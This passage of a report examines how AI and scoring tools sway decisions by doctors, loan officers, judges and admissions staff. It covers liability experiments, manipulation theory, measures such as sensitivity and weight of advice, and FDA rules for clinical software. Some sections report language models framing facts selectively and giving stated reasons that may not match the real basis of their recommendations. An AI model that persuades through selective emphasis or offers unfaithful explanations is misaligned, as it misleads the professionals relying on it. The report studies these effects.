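| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The published article gives 60.07 for the German doctors' rating of the unusual dose with AI support, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

In the 2020 experiment, participants rated the doctor 1.22 points lower if the AI system had recommended the other dose, even though the dose given and the harm that followed were the same. In 2023, the gap among US adults was 0.42. German doctors rated a fictional colleague 0.76 points lower for giving the unusual dose against the system's advice, but their gap for the standard dose was too small to distinguish from chance. The direction is the same in every comparison, but the size varies a good deal, and it isn't clear why the American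 gap shrank.

Tobia and colleagues found that keeping to standard care did not protect doctors who had been advised to depart from it. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose was rated slightly worse than one who followed the advice.

Radiology experiments found a similar penalty for disagreeing with an AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the system had found it.

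AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports that the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when jurors learned that half of the system's alarms were false.

A later experiment by the same group varied whether the radiologist read the scan before the AI alert as well as after it. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read that an AI system had flagged the scan and the radiologist had found no bleed. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only after the alert, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. The lower figure is close to the result without AI in the earlier experiment, although a comparison between two samples is rough. Forming a view before seeing the output, which should reduce anchoring, may therefore also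 protect a doctor who disagrees with the AI from liability. However, it requires reading every scan twice, which a busy department may not have time for.

Doctors can also be blamed for using AI too readily. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. On a scale from 1 to 7, her average rating for clinical skill was 5.93 if she used no AI, 4.99 if she used it to verify her decision and 3.79 if she relied on it as her main tool. The result doesn't contradict the jury experiments, because the doctor's choice harmed no patient in these scenarios and the study didn't compare accepting advice with rejecting it. Together, the findings suggest an uncomfortable strategy for avoiding blame, which is to follow the tool and keep quiet about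 it.

None of these experiments measured what doctors do. Mock jurors read a page of text, hear no expert witnesses and know that the patient suffered. Most real malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The prospect of blame increases a tool's influence on doctors only if they expect to be blamed for disagreeing with it. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, thinks they do, and says that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

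### Manipulation

Noggle (1996) noted in *Manipulative Actions* that people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate their friends, and that philosophers had published little about manipulation. Philosophers still disagree about what it is. Susser and colleagues report three accounts that Noggle later distinguished: influence that bypasses reason, pressure that falls short of coercion, and trickery. Under their own definition, which is closest to the trickery account, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it.

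Suppose a software supplier earns a commission on each loan. It finds that loan officers approve more borderline applications late on Friday, when they are tired, so it programs the software to hold those applications until then. Everything on the screen is true and the officer can refuse any loan, but Susser and colleagues' definition would still class the delay as manipulation. It would not class a red warning that reappears until the officer types a justification as manipulation, because she can see how the warning is influencing her. If manipulation is understood as a form of pressure, the warning might also be manipulative.

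Only some nudges are manipulative by this definition. Susser and colleagues do not consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people reflect. They think a cafeteria is plausibly manipulating people if it puts healthy food at eye level to exploit a bias without their noticing, though they add that a good enough purpose might justify this.

The requirement of intention is hard to apply to software that learns. A system trained only to increase approvals could arrive at the Friday schedule without anyone at the supplier having thought of it. Noggle's account, which Werner (2024) calls influencer-centred in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, also depends on what the influencer intends. On either view, the officer whose software learned the schedule by itself may not have been manipulated, although it affects her as much as if someone had planned it. That effect matters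 more than anyone's intention when deciding whether her use of the tool is advisory.

Manipulation doesn't automatically make a use decisional either. Susser and colleagues regard it as a threat to autonomy, but Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof. A tired loan officer may still refuse the bad loans in her Friday pile despite a supplier's attempt to manipulate her. She has then made the decisions herself, even though the supplier behaved badly.

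### When good reasons take over

Good reasons influence a person through her own judgement, so a decision they lead her to make can still be hers. A doctor who changes a prescription because a colleague reminds her of an allergy has surely not handed over the decision. But influence through good reasons may threaten a person's role in other cases.

But a tool can give only good reasons and still leave some out. Software that lists four true points in favour of refusal but omits the applicant's new job gives the officer no false information. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found both argument and selective emphasis in five language models' answers to everyday questions. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies, and framing, which means presenting facts in a way that favours one reading, appeared in 34.3%. Upvoted human answers to the same questions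 appealed to logic 22.6% of the time. The study used one of the five models to label the replies and did not test whether anyone changed their mind, so the figures describe how the models write and are little evidence of how much they influence people.

The reasons a tool displays may also have little to do with why it made its recommendation. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes testing a language model's recommendation by repeating the question, reordering the options, adding detail and asking about related situations. If a model recommends whichever drug is listed first, its recommendation fails the test, however sensible its stated reasons. A doctor who sees one answer can't detect this, but a hospital can run the tests before it installs the tool. Passing them would not prove the recommendation right, since a model can be consistently wrong.

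Suppose an AI tool can argue well for either of two drugs for the same patient, and the doctor is convinced by whichever argument she reads. She has understood real reasons and agreed with them, but the output has still determined which drug she chooses. Giving good reasons therefore leaves the decision with the doctor only if she can tell a better argument from a worse one, so that an argument for the wrong drug would not convince her.

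Junior doctors are often in the same position with a persuasive consultant, and in those cases people commonly say that the consultant decided. But a junior doctor can at least question the consultant, or ask another one who disagrees. When the advice comes from software, someone may need to deliberately provide her with a second opinion.

### Why influence is compatible with advice

Advice that never changed a decision would be useless, so a fall in prescribing after a hospital installs a prompt is not evidence that clinicians have stopped deciding for themselves. An output can influence a person and still be advisory, as long as the influence gives way when she finds a good reason against the output. Influence through reasons normally gives way like this, provided she can judge the reasons. Anchors and defaults are harder to reconcile with advice, especially when she is in a hurry, because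 they can shape her decision before she has looked for reasons of her own. Covert influence is worse, since she doesn't know there is anything to correct for.

Penalties for disagreeing with a tool make its output less advisory in a different way, because they affect even a person who has judged the case correctly. The loan officer in the model knows that the applicant is a good risk and refuses him anyway. More training or a better explanation would not help her. The bank would have to make overriding the tool less risky for her, for instance by reviewing bad loans just as strictly when she followed the tool as when she overrode it.

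## How to measure a tool's effect on decisions

Lender A and Lender B use the same software, which recommends approving or refusing each loan application, and an officer makes the decision. At both lenders, officers refuse 95% of the applicants whom the tool recommends refusing. An auditor could not tell the lenders apart from these records alone, but their officers would have acted differently if the tool had recommended approving those same applicants. Lender A's officers would still have refused 90% of them, because they read the files and found the applicants to be bad risks, while Lender B's officers would have refused 15%.

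The 95% is an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the tool's output. The override rate is the remaining 5%. Neither rate measures what the officers would have done with a different output, so neither distinguishes these lenders.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is the change in the probability of a decision when the tool's output on the same case changes. For the two lenders:

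sensitivity = P(refusal if the tool recommends refusing) − P(refusal if the tool recommends approving)

Both probabilities refer to the same applicants. Lender A's sensitivity is 95% − 90%, or 5 percentage points, and Lender B's is 95% − 15%, or 80 points.

Comparing refusal rates in ordinary records between applicants the tool recommended refusing and those it recommended approving doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the two groups also differ in other ways. If Lender A's officers refuse 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, the records show a difference of 85 points, but almost all of it comes from the applicants' finances. An officer can't judge the same application afresh under both outputs, so the usual solution is to randomly assign outputs to cases and then compare the groups.

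A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that a judge's decisions can often match a tool's recommendations without being influenced by them. The judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can go free on a signature. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to recommend one or the other. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculated the recommendation in every case but randomly chose whether to show it to the judge. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was shown and 69.9% when it was not, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool. The judge's decisions also differed from about 30% of the recommendations that were not shown, so disagreement alone is not evidence that a judge considered a recommendation and rejected it.

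The 5.6-point difference is the effect of showing the recommendation. This is related to sensitivity but not the same, because nobody altered what the tool recommended. The effect was larger for harsh recommendations. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it.

A low agreement rate puts an upper limit on the tool's sensitivity. If officers refuse only 30% of the people whom the tool recommends refusing, its sensitivity on those people can't exceed 30 points. With a high rate, sensitivity could be low or high. This matters when a court relies on a high rate, as with the finding in the SCHUFA case that a poor score led to refusal in "almost all cases".

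### Weight of advice

When a decision is an amount, such as a credit limit, researchers often measure how far a person moves towards the tool's figure:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their initial figure toward the tool's. Suppose an officer would set a limit of $4,000, the tool then proposes $10,000, and she settles on $8,500. She has moved $4,500 of the $6,000 between the two figures, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the proposal, and 1 means she adopted it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this approach to experiments on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor". For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent measure is the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their initial answer for the tool's.

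The weight can be extreme or undefined when the initial estimate is close to the advice. An officer who begins at $9,900, sees advice of $10,000 and ends at $10,200 has a weight of 3, and if she begins at exactly $10,000 the weight is undefined. Researchers must choose which cases to drop and how to average the rest, and these choices can affect the result. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compared advice from three sources in two ways. It averaged each participant's weight of advice, leaving out cases with a small gap between the initial forecast and the advice and limiting every weight to between 0 and 1. It also ran a regression on all the forecasts pooled together, which gives large gaps more influence.

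| Source of advice | Average weight of advice | Weight from pooled regression |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Enterprise AI comes last by one method and first by the other, with the same people making the same forecasts.

Measuring weight of advice also requires the person to commit to a figure before she sees the tool's. That weakens any anchoring effect, so the experiment may understate the tool's influence in an office where its proposal is already on the screen when she opens the file. Some of the change in her figure could also come from second thoughts she would have had anyway, which only a comparison group without advice can reveal.

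Asking people how convincing they find a tool is a poor substitute for either measure. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ across the groups.

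### An experiment in college admissions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity in real decisions at a selective US university, using 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions cycle. Admissions officers read essays, recommendation letters and school records alongside a score from 1 to 10. The score came from a model that used the university's past decisions to predict each applicant's chance of admission, and the tenth of applicants with the highest predicted chance received a 10.

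The researchers thought it would be wrong to lower applicants' scores deliberately, so they built two models, one trained on a single previous year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it was. When the models disagreed, the applicant was therefore equally likely to get the higher or the lower score.

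Lee and colleagues define sensitivity as the average of

Y(higher score) − Y(lower score)

over the 14,305 applicants about whom the models disagreed, where Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Their estimate was 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. Among applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10, the estimate was slightly negative.

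Admission rates nevertheless rose steadily with the displayed score, probably because the models' scores reflected many of the same strengths that the officers responded to. That pattern alone could be mistaken for evidence that the score was driving decisions.

The effect could still be large enough to matter to an individual applicant. The data rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point, but the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants about whom the models disagreed, so an increase of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chance by roughly a quarter. In about 72% of the disagreements, the scores differed by only one or two points, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger changes, such as a 9 becoming a 2.

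Lee and colleagues point out that officers who pay little attention to the score would produce the same result as officers who rely on it but know that a 6 and a 7 mean much the same. Only the second group would be likely to react if the scores changed drastically. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should spend their time, and used no cut-off. A bank that presents its score as a recommendation could get a very different result.

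### Instructions that staff ignore and scores they never use

A South African lender got a very different result in 2004 with software that involved no AI. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) tested whether loans help people whom lenders narrowly refuse. Loan officers identified 787 such applicants, and a computer then displayed "approve" for some of them at random. Of the applicants with that message, 53% received a loan, compared with 2% of the others. The sensitivity was about 50 percentage points, even though the officers had just decided to refuse all of these applicants.

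Managers had told the officers to follow the message in all cases, so it was a directive. The officers still disregarded it nearly half the time, partly because the lender's pay arrangements gave them a reason to avoid risky loans. Lender B's officers are free to reject a recommendation, yet their sensitivity is 80 points. So an organisation's rules don't reliably show how much an output affects decisions.

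A tool can also change how people work without its output changing their minds. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a trial at a Colombian bank where committees decide on small-business loans. For each application, the committee was randomly assigned to receive no credit score, a score at the start, or a score only after recording a provisional decision. When committees had a score, the share of applications they left undecided fell by more than 40%. When the score came late, three-quarters of the improvement occurred before anyone had seen it, and committees almost never reversed a provisional decision afterwards.

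Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score made committees work harder, perhaps because members worried about looking like poor judges of risk. An experiment that only compared high scores with low ones would have missed this effect. The admissions experiment couldn't have detected one like it because every applicant had a score. The difference between expecting a score and seeing a high or low one matters to the affected person, because a committee that reads her file more carefully because it expects a score still makes the decision itself.

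### Appropriate reliance

A use can still be advisory when sensitivity is high, provided the person would have rejected a wrong output. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it. About half of them used a pair of measures that require the person to give her own answer first:

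- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which she started wrong and the tool was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which she started right and the tool was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Both leave out the cases in which she and the tool agreed from the start, because those show nothing about how she handles advice.

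*Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how these abilities combine into overall accuracy. Let p be the probability that the person is right on her own and q the probability that the tool is right. Let H be the share of correct advice she takes when she started wrong (her relative AI reliance), and F the share of wrong advice she takes when she started right (one minus her relative self-reliance). If her mistakes and the tool's are unrelated, then:

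accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The doctor in the earlier example would choose the right drug for 80 patients in 100, and her tool is right for 95. Both are right for 76 patients, only the doctor is right for 4, and only the tool is right for 19. If H is 80% and F is 20%, she handles advice rather well, and her final choice is right for an average of 94.4 patients (76 + 3.2 + 15.2). A colleague of equal skill who accepts every output is right for 95.

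The colleague gets slightly better results and never rejects the tool's advice. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a use is advisory, and a hospital that evaluates its doctors only on accuracy might reward the one who has stopped deciding. Relative self-reliance clearly distinguishes the two, at 80% for the doctor and 0% for her colleague. But it depends on the 4 patients in 100 for whom the doctor's first judgment is right and the tool is wrong. A hospital would need about 1,250 patients to collect 50 such cases, and more if the tool improved, because it would make fewer mistakes for doctors to catch.

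The existing studies don't fill this gap. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and that seven used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. The studies' percentages are therefore weak evidence about experienced doctors or loan officers.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only if they can establish which answer was right. Often they can't, because nobody learns whether an applicant refused by a bank would have repaid the loan, or whether someone jailed by a court would have reoffended if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes this as the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. In college admissions, there may be no right answer at all.

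Sensitivity avoids the problem, since it records only whether the decision changes. A randomised trial can also show whether a tool reduces mistakes even when nobody can count them all. In the bail trial, the judge makes a mistake by releasing someone on a signature who then commits a crime, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The court can count mistaken releases but not mistaken demands for bail. Let g be the unknown share of people who would behave well if released on a signature. Then:

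error rate = (released and offended) + g − (released and behaved well)

Because the judge saw the recommendation in a random selection of cases, g is the same on average with and without it. Subtracting one error rate from the other removes g and leaves only quantities found in the court's records. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the error rates, so the recommendations changed some of the judge's decisions without making them noticeably more accurate.

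Random approvals can also reveal hidden outcomes. The South African lender found some evidence that the loans its officers would normally have refused were profitable, though less so than its ordinary loans. That gave it reason to think its officers had been too strict.

An organisation can also run the stability tests that Vardi and Sedoc propose for language models. In all seven models, recommendations that survived more of the tests tended to be those on which independent people agreed, and the pattern was statistically significant in six. The tests examine only the advice, but a hospital could combine them with a check on how doctors respond. If a model changes its preferred drug when the options appear in a different order, the hospital can check whether doctors follow both versions. If they do, the order of the options is affecting which drug they choose, and the hospital can identify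 this problem without knowing which drug is better.

### How an organisation could run a test

A bank could first record what the tool would recommend while officers decide without seeing it, to learn how often they would agree with it anyway. The bank could then show the recommendation in some cases and hide it in others. To measure sensitivity, it would also need to vary the recommendation itself, perhaps by using two equally good models, as the university did.

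The simplest design is to choose at random which applications come with a recommendation. But officers learn from the tool, so after a month an officer may read files differently even when the recommendation is hidden. Her unassisted decisions then no longer show how she would work if she had never used the tool. The Colombian trial found signs of this learning. By the fourth month, committees were deciding more of the applications that came without a score.

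Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomising by case gives biased estimates if people gradually come to trust a tool too much, ignore it, or learn when to trust it. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with changes like these. They propose randomising by person. Some officers always have the tool and some never do, while others start or stop using it at staggered dates. The bank can then make four comparisons:

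- The total effect compares officers who have always had the tool with officers who never have.
- The immediate effect compares officers using it for the first time with officers who never have.
- The habituation effect compares long-standing users with first-time users.
- The skilling effect compares officers who have just lost the tool with officers who never had it.

The total effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. A tool might help officers in the first week and harm them by the sixth month, and the total alone would not show the change. If officers who lose the tool decide worse than those who never had it, they have probably lost some skill.

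This design requires many officers, so a small bank may have to randomise by case instead. The number of applications it needs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap like Lender A's (95% against 90%), it would need about 435 applications in each group, or more if a few officers handle most of them. It could detect Lender B's larger gap with fewer than ten.

The bank should also report borderline applications separately. An average sensitivity of 5 points could mean 5 points on every application, or 0 on the 90% that are easy and 50 on the 10% that are borderline. In the second case, the tool has considerable influence over the applications that need an officer's judgment.

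### Ethical limits on varying advice

One way to measure sensitivity is to show officers a false recommendation and see whether they follow it, but this could deny a real applicant a loan she deserves. For this reason, Lee and colleagues reject deliberately giving applicants a less favourable score. Their two-model design avoids using a model known to be worse, but they acknowledge that it still had real consequences for applicants who happened to be shown with the lower of their two scores.

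The South African experiment changed decisions only in the applicants' favour, because everyone in it had already been refused. But a loan that costs 200% a year could still harm them. Six to twelve months later, applicants whom the computer had marked "approve" were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry, but they reported more stress and depression.

Karlan and Zinman's *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (2011) describes a later experiment at a lender near Manila that also refused people at random. Software gave applicants with middling scores a 60% or 85% chance of approval. It marked 329 of them "reject", and only five of those received a loan. Of the 1,272 it marked "approve", 351 received none, in some cases because they withdrew or failed a later check. Neither the applicants nor the loan officers knew that chance was involved. The lender was unsure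 about all these applicants and learned something by lending to some of them, but an applicant whom the software rejected despite an 85% chance of approval could not find out why or object.

Testing a tool's influence on old cases is safer because no one can be harmed by a wrong decision. A bank can give loan officers closed files with altered recommendations, much as mammography reader studies give radiologists old scans with incorrect suggestions. But the officers may guess that it is a test, and they know that no auditor will ask them about a default, so the results don't reflect the fear of blame that can make real recommendations hard to reject.

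An organisation can sometimes measure a tool's effect without changing how the tool is used, by comparing cases just above and just below the threshold that triggers its advice. Patients whose estimated risk of a resistant organism is 9.9% are medically almost identical to those at 10.1%, but only the first group's doctors see the INSPIRE prompt. If prescribing differs sharply between the two groups, the prompt is the likely reason. A bank can make the same comparison between applicants on either side of the score at which its software starts to recommend refusal. The result applies only to cases near the threshold, so it can't show whether a doctor would follow the prompt when it was badly wrong.

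## When clinical software supports a doctor and when it directs one

Regulators usually have to decide whether to review a product before anyone has measured its effect on doctors. US law therefore classifies software by what its maker intends it to do. The FDA does not review clinical software that meets four criteria, because the law does not count it as a medical device. Other clinical software generally is a device, and its maker may have to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. The EU generally treats software that makes recommendations about an individual patient as a device, even if a doctor makes the decision.

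The exemption makes most sense as a division of labour between doctors and the FDA. Someone should check the software's conclusions, and the FDA leaves this to the doctor if she is in a position to do it, and otherwise examines the software itself. The weakness is that a doctor who could check the conclusions may not do so, in which case nobody checks them.

### The four criteria

The statute, as published by govinfo, the US government's document service, exempts software that meets all of these conditions:

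1. **Inputs.** It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. **Information.** Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
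4. **Review.** Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend her to "rely primarily" on them in diagnosing or treating a patient.

The FDA explains how it reads these criteria in guidance dated 29 January 2026. It replaced a 6 January version that contained a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The guidance is not binding, but makers can use it to see which products the agency intends to pursue.

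The criteria on inputs and information classify software by the kind of data it handles. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses the stream is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Only the criteria on recommendations and review concern who makes the decision.

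### "Influence" and "direct"

Under the recommendation criterion, the FDA accepts software intended to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a health care decision, but not software intended to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. Software that changes a doctor's mind can therefore still count as supporting her, just as it can still count as advising her.

The FDA distinguishes influence from direction mainly by the form of the output. A list of treatment options meets the criterion, even if it is ranked from best to worst, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. A recommendation of one drug therefore fails just as a directive does, although a doctor is free to refuse the recommendation. Yet the statute protects software that provides "recommendations", and in ordinary English a recommendation often names one thing.

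The list format also protects less than it seems to, because a doctor in a hurry may choose the top item every time, and the list can leave out the drug she should have chosen. It does at least show her that there is a choice to make.

"Rely primarily", in the review criterion, concerns the doctor's grounds for her decision. The FDA wants her to rely on her own judgement instead of on the recommendation. If software shows that a patient's kidneys are failing and she lowers the dose for that reason, she is relying on a fact she can confirm, but if she lowers it because the software recommends it, she is relying on the software. The law sets no percentage for "primarily" and refers to the maker's intention, so a product designed in good faith for independent review might still qualify even if doctors relied on it heavily.

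### How the reading changed after 2022

The statute's wording has not changed since 2016, but the FDA has changed its interpretation more than once. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes the 2022 guidance as significantly narrowing the exemption compared with a 2019 draft. The 2026 guidance widened it again. The table compares the FDA's 2022 text with the current one.

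| | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A single risk score | Fails, as a specific output | Same lenient treatment, where a single score is clinically appropriate |
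| Urgent decisions | Fail both the recommendation and review criteria | Count under the review criterion |
| Degree of automation | Counts under the recommendation criterion | Counts under the review criterion |

Under this lenient treatment, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to apply the rules to it. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises makers, points out that the agency can still regulate these tools. In Hardian Health's view, the FDA still expects the software to list the appropriate options, and accepts a single recommendation when only one option is appropriate. It says the guidance is commonly misread as accepting any single recommendation.

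This condition is reasonable because software that shows only one of three equally suitable drugs has made a choice that belonged to the doctor, which isn't the case when only one drug is suitable. But someone has to establish that only one is suitable, and Hardian Health notes that the guidance leaves unclear how a software maker should justify this. In one of the FDA's own examples, the software suggests several possible diagnoses, or a single one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". The software itself calculates how improbable they are, so a mistake in that calculation could produce the wrong diagnosis and also hide the right one.

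The 2022 guidance argued that a single output makes automation bias more likely, because users tend to accept it without considering other information. The 2026 text keeps the definition of automation bias and the warning that urgency makes it worse, but drops the passage about single outputs. It gives no evidence that the concern was mistaken.

Critics had attacked the 2022 reading for going beyond the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that these critics included the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*, the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson objected in particular to the time-pressure test, which Congress had not written into the law. Moving that test to the review criterion partly addresses his objection,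 because the statute does require that the software enable independent review, and doctors need time to do that.

Lawyers disagree about how much the new version matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in the FDA's approach to digital health. The change is considerable for a maker whose product gives one recommendation or one risk score, but the FDA treats software for emergencies as it did before.

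### Pairs that differ in one feature

In its guidance, the FDA shows where it draws the line using pairs of nearly identical products. In each pair below, it regulates one version and declines to enforce device rules against the other.

| Rules not enforced | Regulated as a device | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
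| Drafts a report, with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings | Input |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours | Time |
| Assigns a patient with chronic back pain to one course of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury | Time |

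In both versions of the antibiotic example, the doctor sees one drug, considers it and orders it or something else. The second version is a device because spectroscopy, which measures how a sample interacts with light, produces a signal. One defence of this distinction is that doctors can discuss symptoms and hospital stays with each other but can't check a spectrum by eye. This defence is weaker for images, because a radiologist can look at a scan and disagree with the software about it. She may find that easier than checking a statistical model with 60 variables. The input criterion largely preserves an older boundary, since the FDA had regulated software that analyses images and signals for many years before the exemption.

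The INSPIRE prompt resembles the FDA's antibiotic example but does not clearly match it. If several standard drugs would suit a patient, a prompt that named only one would fall outside the lenient policy, but a prompt that listed them all would meet the recommendation criterion. The FDA's example also does not specify how ill the patient is, and elsewhere the guidance classes an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device. The FDA might therefore regulate an antibiotic suggestion more strictly for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing than for a stable one.

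The cardiovascular pair bears more directly on who decides. A doctor who learns that a patient has a high risk over the coming years can look up how the software reached its estimate, repeat a test and discuss the result at the next appointment. If the software instead predicts a possible heart attack tonight, the doctor has to decide whether to send the patient to hospital. She can still disagree with the software, but she may not have time to look for evidence that it is wrong.

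At a public briefing in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an agency official explained that the 24-hour version fails because the doctor lacks time to consider the basis of the prediction. He added that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails. Use in intensive care does not settle the matter either. The test is how long the doctor has, which can differ from how soon the harm may come. The National Law Review had complained that the 2022 guidance never defined a time-critical decision, and the 2026 version does not define one either.

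The FDA's approach to time is also limited because it considers the urgency of the medical problem but not the doctor's workload. A ten-year risk estimate is not urgent, yet a doctor with eight minutes per patient may have less time to examine it than a hospital specialist has to examine a prediction about tomorrow.

### What the doctor must be able to see

The FDA recommends that makers meet the review criterion by stating whom the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they developed and tested it, in language the doctor can understand. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the algorithm is. Since 2026 the FDA has also asked makers to put the most important information first and leave further detail for those who want it, so that the doctor isn't overloaded.

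Two of the FDA's examples are classified differently because only one lets the doctor retrace the software's steps. Both products rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression, and neither is for urgent decisions. The cancer software meets the criterion because it gives the doctor the full studies, a short summary of how strong each one is, and the studies that best match her patient. The depression software does not provide the full studies or identify the closest matches, so it is a device.

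Retracing the reasons for a recommendation is harder when the software is a large language model. The official at the March briefing said that such software may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. But a model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its answer, so a doctor who finds them sound has reviewed an argument for the drug, but not necessarily the model's basis for choosing it. That may be enough if the argument is correct and complete. Hardian Health also points out that users of general medical chat tools such as OpenEvidence can type in anything, including a request for one specific diagnosis, so it is unclear whether these tools are devices.

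### Whether a doctor who can review will do so

In its favourable examples, the FDA assumes that the professional will have "sufficient time and training" to assess the underlying studies. This is realistic for some doctors. A cancer specialist choosing a treatment that will last for months has a strong reason to read the studies, and may already know them.

Expecting a doctor to check the basis of each recommendation is less realistic for routine decisions. Suppose a hospital doctor receives 20 recommendations in a shift and needs three minutes to check each one, or an hour in total. If the software is right 98% of the time, she will catch about one mistake every two or three shifts, provided she recognises it. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that she will check less as the software improves, and nothing in the review criterion counteracts this. Better explanations could also reduce checking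 if she takes their presence as a sign that the software is trustworthy.

Being able to see the evidence doesn't guarantee independent judgement even when a person does look, as the mammogram experiment showed.

The exemption has a reasonable defence against this. A regulator cannot monitor every doctor, and each doctor is a licensed professional with her own duties to the patient. The information can be useful even if most doctors ignore it. A hospital pharmacist might read it before the hospital buys the software, or one sceptical doctor might find a flaw that affects everyone. If the FDA required proof that each user reviewed each recommendation, it would probably have to regulate textbooks as well.

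These benefits are a reason for disclosure, but they don't show that doctors avoid relying primarily on the software. Makers could gather evidence on that point. The guidance says some developers may need usability testing to determine whether they meet the review criterion. When asked at the briefing how to design such a test, the official said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request results if it doubted a product. One suitable test would have doctors treat simulated patients at the pace of a normal shift, with a few wrong recommendations among the right ones, and count how many of the wrong ones they rejected. This would measure relative self-reliance if the doctors recorded their own answers before seeing the software's. A maker whose users rejected almost none would have trouble arguing that its design enables independent review.

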